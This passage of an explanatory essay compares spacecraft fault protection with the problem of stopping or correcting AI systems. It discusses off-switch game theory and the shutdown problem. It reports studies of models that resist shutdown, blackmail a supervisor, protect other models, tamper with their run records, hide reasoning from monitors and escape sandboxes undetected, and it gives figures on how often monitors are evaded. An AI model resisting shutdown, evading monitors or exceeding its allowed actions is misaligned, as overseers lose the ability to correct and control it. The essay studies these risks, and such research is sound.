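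Foreign buyers might avoid such chips. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the same objection to chips that are only tracked, and a foreign-controlled off switch would presumably worry buyers more. A country that bought or built chips without the switch would escape the dependence. Ansari warns that licensing is feasible only while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips, and that this period may end before the hardware is ready.

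The regulator also has no automatic control over chips already sold. The H100 appears to have the security features that the firmware version needs, so an update could extend control to many of them. Petrie suggests making the update a condition of the warranty or of future purchases. That would give honest owners a reason to install it, but a smuggler who expects no warranty or future purchases would keep the old firmware. At the processor failure rates estimated from Meta's data, between 70 and 88 percent of today's chips would still work after four years.

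Those older chips would be a shrinking share of the world's compute if production kept growing. This matters for training the largest models, which takes many thousands of processors at once. Petrie's 2025 design is meant to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more. But 16 older GPUs can run the largest Llama 3 model, so a licensing system could meet that goal and still leave plenty of hardware on which an escaped copy could run.

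## Systems that can act against being stopped or changed

A capable AI system might work against the controls people place on it, and spacecraft engineers have never had to design for a craft that does this. Voyager 2's faulty relay has cut off part of the transmitter and issued other unwanted commands, but these were malfunctions rather than attempts to keep the spacecraft running.

### What fault protection leaves out

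According to Morgan, JPL's automatic fault protection doesn't usually have to cover operators' mistakes, sabotage, or errors in the design of the hardware or software, though engineers may add such protection where it is practical. They also assume that only one fault happens at a time, so the hardware must keep a failure in one unit from spreading to its spare.

These assumptions are reasonable for parts that break at random, but much weaker for an AI system that pursues a goal and can predict what its operators will do.

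A model's goals emerge from training rather than being written line by line, so they may differ from what the developer intended. Such a mismatch is a design error, and errors of this kind may be the main reason people need an off switch. A spacecraft can switch from a broken receiver to its spare, but switching to another copy of the model doesn't remove a design error, because every copy has it.

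Protections that work well against random faults can fail against deliberate sabotage by the system itself. Suppose engineers have protected a system against 99 of the 100 ways it could go wrong, all equally likely. A random fault would get past the protections once in 100 times, but a system that can examine all 100 ways and choose among them could do so every time. Engineers guarding against random faults can concentrate on the most likely failures and accept a small gap. When the system is a capable opponent, whether a gap exists matters more than its size.

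The assumption of one fault at a time fails because a single goal can cause several failures at once. A stuck valve doesn't make the pressure gauge give false readings, but a system that expects people to stop it could have a reason to hide what it is doing, mislead the people who ask, and ignore the order when it comes. Because it could act on that expectation alone, the fault might begin before anyone sends a command.

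An AI monitor can also fail together with the model it monitors. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that developers often use one advanced AI model to monitor another. This is most useful if the two don't share faults. But Fortune (2026) reports on a University of California study in which models acted to keep other models from being shut down, and did so more often when they knew that other models were present. The researchers suggest that the models may be copying human patterns of protecting others, or may have a general aversion to harming other agents. Under either explanation, a monitor might fail to report the behavior it was meant to catch.

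### The off-switch game

A system can resist being stopped even if nobody gave it a wish to survive, because most goals are easier to reach while the system is running. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) works out when a system would still have a reason to leave its off switch alone.

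In their game, a robot considering an action has three options. It can act at once, bypassing the person in charge. It can propose the action and wait for the person to either permit it or switch the robot off. Or it can switch itself off, which has a value of zero. The robot aims to do what is best for the person but is unsure what that is.

Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth, on average,

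$$0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times (-10) = 2.$$

A perfect overseer would permit the action when it is good and switch the robot off when it is bad. Waiting is then worth

$$0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 0 = 6.$$

The advantage of 4 comes from the harm that the overseer prevents. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot like this never loses by waiting for a perfectly rational person to decide, and that it gains if it thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

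People make mistakes, though. Let $e$ be the chance that the overseer decides wrongly, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is now worth

$$0.6 \times 10\,(1-e) - 0.4 \times 10\,e = 6 - 10e,$$

which is more than 2 only if $e$ is below 40 percent. This figure isn't a coincidence. If the robot thinks the action is good with probability $p$, where $p$ is at least one half, waiting beats acting by

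$$10\,(1 - p - e).$$

The robot expects its own judgement to be wrong with probability $1-p$, so it has a reason to defer only if it thinks the overseer is wrong less often than that. At 60 percent confidence, it would defer to an overseer who is wrong almost 40 percent of the time, but at 99 percent it would defer only to one who is wrong less than 1 percent of the time. If it is certain that the action is good, it gains nothing by waiting even for a perfect overseer, and any chance that the overseer is wrong is a reason not to wait.

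Sometimes a machine is right not to defer to a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. The problem is that in the game the car also judges whether its overseer is as unreliable as a toddler. Suppose a good action is worth 10, a bad one −10 and stopping 0. The action has a 60 percent chance of being good, but the robot estimates 99 percent, and the overseer errs 5 percent of the time. The robot acts at once and scores 2 on average, when waiting for the overseer would have scored 5.5.

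Designers could try to prevent this by making the robot less certain about what people want. The paper finds that a robot that is too uncertain achieves less for them, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. The paper also replaces the fixed error rate above with a model in which people err mostly when little is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any pattern of error and any beliefs, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

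A bigger limitation is that the overseer is the robot's only source of information in the game. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs elsewhere and then decide for itself. The game also assumes that the robot's goal is the overseer's good. A system whose training gave it some other goal could be very uncertain about what people want and still have no reason to wait for their decision.

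### When the answer takes days

The original game has no penalty for waiting. Adding one goes beyond the paper, but it matters for distant systems. If waiting lowers the payoff by $c$, deferring to a perfect overseer is worth $6-c$, so deferring is better than acting immediately only if $c$ is below 4.

If each hour of delay reduces the payoff by 0.1, the robot would wait up to 40 hours. A craft one light-day from Earth would need 48 hours to send a question and receive an answer, so it would act without asking. If the overseer also errs 10 percent of the time, the limit falls to 30 hours. Long delays probably raise the error rate as well, because the overseer is judging a situation that may have changed.

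Delay can come from slow human review as well as from distance, because an AI agent can do a great deal of work while a person reads a message. If each minute of pausing reduced the agent's payoff by 1, it would wait less than four minutes for a perfect overseer. In OpenAI's September incident, a person took three minutes just to begin the review.

When Voyager's engineers patched its error routine, they weighed the drawbacks of waiting and chose a rule for the craft to follow. In the off-switch game, the robot weighs them itself, using its own estimates of the delay, the overseer's competence and the value of the action.

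### Corrigibility and the shutdown problem

A system is corrigible if it is disposed to accept being stopped, corrected or modified by its legitimate operators. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out a fuller list of criteria that Nate Soares and colleagues proposed in 2015. By these criteria, a corrigible agent tolerates or helps with attempts to alter it or turn it off, doesn't manipulate or deceive its programmers, tends to repair safety measures that break, and preserves people's ability to correct it as it changes.

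An agent that doesn't resist being shut down may still fail to keep its off switch working. Suppose that continuing is worth 100 to an agent and being shut down is worth nothing. Its designers could add a bonus of 100 whenever someone shuts it down, so that both outcomes are worth the same. The agent then has no reason to stop anyone from using the switch, but it also has no reason to repair it. If the effort of a repair counts as even a small loss to the agent, it will leave the switch broken.

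The philosopher Elliott Thornley's narrower version, the shutdown problem, is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley proved that these requirements conflict for a broad class of agents. The proof assumes, among other things, that the agent has consistent preferences and cares only about outcomes, not about whether it has interfered with the button.

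Suppose an agent expects an outcome worth 10 if it keeps running and one worth 4 if somebody shuts it down. There is a 50 percent chance that someone will press the button, which the agent could reduce to 10 percent. The two choices are then worth

$$0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 4 = 7 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 4 = 9.4,$$

so it interferes. If the values were the other way round, it would try to get the button pressed. It leaves the button alone only if it has no preference between the two outcomes.

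Thornley's proposed solution builds on that exception. The agent should have preferences only between courses of events of equal duration. It can prefer a good hour's work to a bad one, but has no preference between an hour's work and a day's. Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents this way in small grid worlds where they collected coins and could press a button to make the game last longer. The agents learned to choose between long and short games almost at random and to collect nearly as many coins as possible in whatever time they had.

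Thorstad objects that this costs too much. If a short game offers one coin and a long one offers 99, an ordinary agent takes the long game and gets 99. An agent that chooses at random between them averages

$$\frac{1 + 99}{2} = 50.$$

If the agent has only two running times to choose from, it can lose at most about half of what was available, but that is still a lot to ask a company selling the system to accept. Some of the loss is unavoidable because an agent that values extra running time also has a reason to postpone a shutdown.

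*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) considers another proposal, building agents that want to be shut down. If such an agent gained a dangerous ability, such as escaping from its test environment, it would have no reason to use it to keep running. Soares and colleagues had already raised the main objection, that the agent might manipulate people into switching it off, possibly by frightening or harming them. The proposal's supporters think this problem is manageable.

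Thorstad also doubts that the theorem shows much about emergencies. He gives the example of his dog, which would like to eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when he asks. Similarly, an agent that received an urgent request to stop would learn that people expect something terrible if it continues. It would then have a reason to stop if it cared about people's wishes or if a catastrophe would harm its own goals. Thorstad argues that concluding it would resist anyway requires a further assumption about its goals that nobody has adequately defended.

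That is a fair objection to using the theorem as proof that disaster is likely. It is less reassuring to someone designing an off switch, because the switch is meant for cases where training has given the system the wrong goals, and Thorstad's answer works only if the system still has enough of the right ones.

Another theorem, by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár, concerns situations unlike any in training. For every set of rewards that would lead an agent to shut down, they construct another that would lead it to continue, by swapping the reward for being off with the reward for a state the agent can keep returning to. If training makes all these sets of rewards equally likely and there are nine such states, the agent shuts down at most one time in ten. Thorstad replies that models don't learn like this, and that a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake will probably not steal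 an albino snake either, even if it has never met one.

### Cooperation that rests on need

Whatever its goals, a system that needs people's electricity, money or repairs has a further reason to do as they ask. Let $G$ be what it would gain by ignoring an instruction, $S$ what it would lose if people withheld the supply, and $q$ the chance that they would notice and do so. It has a reason to comply if

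$$qS > G.$$

If $G$ is 3, $S$ is 10 and $q$ is one half, the expected loss is 5, which is more than $G$, so the system does better by complying. If it then finds another source for 80 percent of what it needs, $S$ falls to 2 and the expected loss falls to 1. The system no longer does better by complying, even though its goals haven't changed. A self-funding agent would reach that point with its sponsor once it could pay its own computing bills.

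This reason to cooperate is valuable because it applies even to a system with bad goals, but it also makes good behaviour harder to interpret. A system that complies because it needs people's electricity may act for years just like one that complies because it cares what people want. Only the first would change once it no longer needed the supply, and earlier tests might not tell them apart.

If a system would lose everything by obeying an order to shut down permanently, the threat of cutting its power gives it no further reason to obey. Its dependence on that power still helps people, because they can cut the power without the system's agreement.

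### Do models stop when told to?

Early tests asked language models about their preferences. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Perez and colleagues in which larger models expressed a stronger wish to preserve their goals, and models with more training on human ratings expressed a stronger wish to avoid shutdown.

Later tests gave models a chance to act. In a 2025 experiment that Thorstad describes, Claude 4 read fictional emails from which it could infer that a supervisor planned to shut it down at five o'clock and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

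The most debated experiments come from the research group Palisade. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a list of mathematics problems. Partway through, the models learned that asking for the next problem would trigger a script to shut them down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. According to Thorstad, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted 88 to 95 percent of the time.

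When the researchers told the models to allow the shutdown, resistance fell to 2 percent for o3 and to zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67 percent of the time when also told that the shutdown mattered more than its current task. Its rate fell to 2 percent only when the shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction". *Existential Indifference* (2026) cites Palisade's work as finding resistance of up to 97 percent despite an explicit instruction not to interfere, presumably with a different version of the prompt.

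Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thought that unclear instructions could explain the results. The models were told to solve the problems and that the next one would end the session, but not how to reconcile the two. When the researchers explained how the models should let themselves be shut down, resistance disappeared in the three models they tested. It also disappeared when they said the shutdown was happening because a more capable system would replace the model, which should have given a model trying to preserve itself a reason to resist.

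This is good evidence against a general drive to survive in those models, but the argument from fetching the coffee doesn't depend on one. A system that avoids shutdown to finish its task is doing what the theory predicts, and it could do the same in a more serious setting. The remaining disagreement is over how far an instruction can solve the problem. A strong drive to finish tasks is fairly harmless if people can reliably put "stop when we say so" above every other goal, but if they have to anticipate each conflict and write a sentence about it, they will miss some.

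In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested this in more ordinary work. They took records of AI agents writing software and operating computers, inserted a stop request at one of ten points, and recorded what a model did next. Seven models each faced six kinds of request at all ten points in 150 tasks, for a total of 63,000 tests. A model could check a digital signature on the request before deciding, much as a spacecraft checks the authentication tag on a command.

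Models failed to comply in 0.8 percent of tests on one set of software tasks, 3.6 percent on a set of command-line tasks and 1.4 percent on recordings of real developers at work. The highest rate was 11.7 percent, for the open model Qwen 3.8 27B on the command-line tasks. On the developer recordings, four of the seven models complied in all 3,000 of their tests. Rates this low don't fit the assumption in Krakovna and Kramár's theorem very well. However, they varied enough between settings that a model's record in one was a poor guide to its record in another.

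Low rates still matter when there are many agents. If 1.4 percent of 10,000 agents ignored an order to stop, 140 would keep working.

Without the signature check, Qwen's failures on the command-line tasks rose from 11.7 to 47.5 percent, and those of Anthropic's Fable 5 rose from zero to 23 percent. A spacecraft that rejects a genuine command fails in the same way. Models also made the opposite error when the researchers hid unauthorised requests to stop in files that the agents read. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases, Grok 4.6 in 15, Fable 5 in one and Qwen in none. Most of the models that stopped reliably were also easy for a stranger to stop when they had no way to check who was asking.

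The models sometimes disobeyed a request even after checking its signature. On the developer recordings, about 61 percent of the failures came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. A spacecraft's receiver passes on a verified command for execution, but these models still had to decide whether to obey. One, Kimi K3, verified a scheduled shutdown and then asked to postpone it because its finished work was "unsubmitted". When it received a warning that its computing budget was nearly used up, along with an order to stop, it treated the warning as a reason to hurry.

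These explanations fit an urge to finish the task better than a wish to survive, but they are weak evidence about motives. On the first set of software tasks, the models gave no explanation for about half of their failures. On both sets of benchmark tasks, most of the models that failed to stop kept working without refusing, so operators who watched only for refusals would have missed them.

Agreeing to be replaced is different from agreeing to stop. *Existential Indifference* describes a 2026 benchmark, TBSP, in which a model decides whether a company should upgrade its software, once as the system in use and once as the proposed replacement. If the model invents switching costs when it would be replaced, but dismisses the same costs when it would be the replacement, the researchers infer a bias towards preserving itself. This avoids some of the confusion over Palisade's instructions, because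 the benchmark compares each model with itself on the same question. But it tests only what a model recommends, and a model that argues against being replaced might still accept the decision.

### Visible reasoning as telemetry

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. Operators can read this text, often with the help of another model, and may see a problem before it causes harm. The text serves some of the same purposes as a spacecraft's telemetry. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines a system's monitorability as how well people can tell, from its actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

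AI systems are becoming harder to monitor. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's December post, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties monitoring depends on are weakening, some faster than they had expected. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) gives the main figures.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote no working when it solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit was about six minutes for the models AISI had tested before. Models that need to write down less leave less reasoning for people to read. Recent models are also better at leaving particular content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures for how often models do this in ordinary use.

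AISI also asked models to break out of simulated sandboxes, which are closed environments that limit what a program can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45 percent of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm. Earlier models had stayed below 15 percent. The figure leaves out the 64 percent of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused the task. If it made an attempt in all the others, undetected escapes came to

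$$0.36 \times 0.45 \approx 16 \text{ percent}$$

of all runs. AISI was testing a version from before the release, with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

Unlike a voltage sensor's output, a model's reasoning can depend on whether anyone is looking at it. In 96 percent of runs in one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being tested. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that its evaluators were reading its reasoning. OpenAI found that agents wrote noticeably less when it told them a monitor was watching.

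A model's written reasoning can also mislead when the model isn't trying to hide anything. In July 2026 Anthropic's Mythos 5 attacked real people's software during an AISI security test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) repeated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it would say that an attack would harm real people. An operator who trusted the written reasoning would have been misled, much as STEREO Behind's software was when a failed gyroscope kept sending readings.

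AI operators therefore need evidence from outside the model, such as records of network traffic that the model can't alter. Voyager 1's engineers had outside evidence in the strength of its radio signal. Operators also need to protect their records. OpenAI reported that its agents had tried to tamper with the records of their own runs. The agents' reasoning stayed readable in those cases, and METR found no evidence that they had succeeded in altering it.

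AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning. It sees no sign that the trend will reverse on its own. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) gives some reasons. Better pretraining and some architecture changes let models reason more without writing their reasoning down, and later stages of training can give them more control over what they write. Most of these steps also make models more capable, so developers would have to give up some capability to avoid them.

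### Which spacecraft methods still help

Methods for controlling spacecraft vary considerably in how much they rely on the system they control, often depending on where engineers place the mechanism.

| Method | Version that works without cooperation | Version that needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Command authentication | A server checks the order and stops the model | The model checks the order and decides whether to stop |
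| Command-loss timer | Separate hardware cuts off computing when the timer expires | The model runs the timer and stops itself |
| Safe mode | Operators take away its tools and network access | The model limits its own activity |
| Telemetry | Outside measurements of power, processors and network traffic | The model's own reports and reasoning |
| Software updates | Operators replace the model on machines they control | A copy elsewhere has to install the update |
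| Limits on actions | Other software blocks forbidden actions | The model follows written rules |

OpenAI's Control Room works without the model's cooperation, but a model might interfere if it gained access to the software that enforces the stop. The same is true of a licence check built into a chip. These controls are only as reliable as the barrier between them and the system, so engineers have to design that barrier to withstand sabotage as well as accidents.

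Some spacecraft methods would be wrong for an AI system that resisted correction. Voyager's backup mission load and its many automatic recoveries keep it working when nobody can reach it, which is what an operator would least want from such a system. A command-loss timer could still be useful, but it would have to stop the system, after a safe handover to people if the system runs something like a hospital's equipment.

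Testing on the ground also depends partly on the system's cooperation. A model that picks up signs of a test might behave better because of them, unlike Perseverance's software in a simulator, so its good behaviour is weaker evidence. Biyani and colleagues found that outside judges were less likely to recognise their tests as tests when the tests were built from real developers' conversations, which should help. Engineers can test a stop mechanism outside the model more directly, by cutting off a running model and measuring how long the shutdown takes.

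Operators can restore an older version of a system without its consent if they control the machines it runs on. This is the usual remedy after a bad spacecraft update, but it works only if the older version lacks the fault. When a patch introduces a mistake, engineers can go back to the copy from before the patch. A wrong goal may have formed gradually over months of training, so operators would have to find out when it formed to know which copy to restore.
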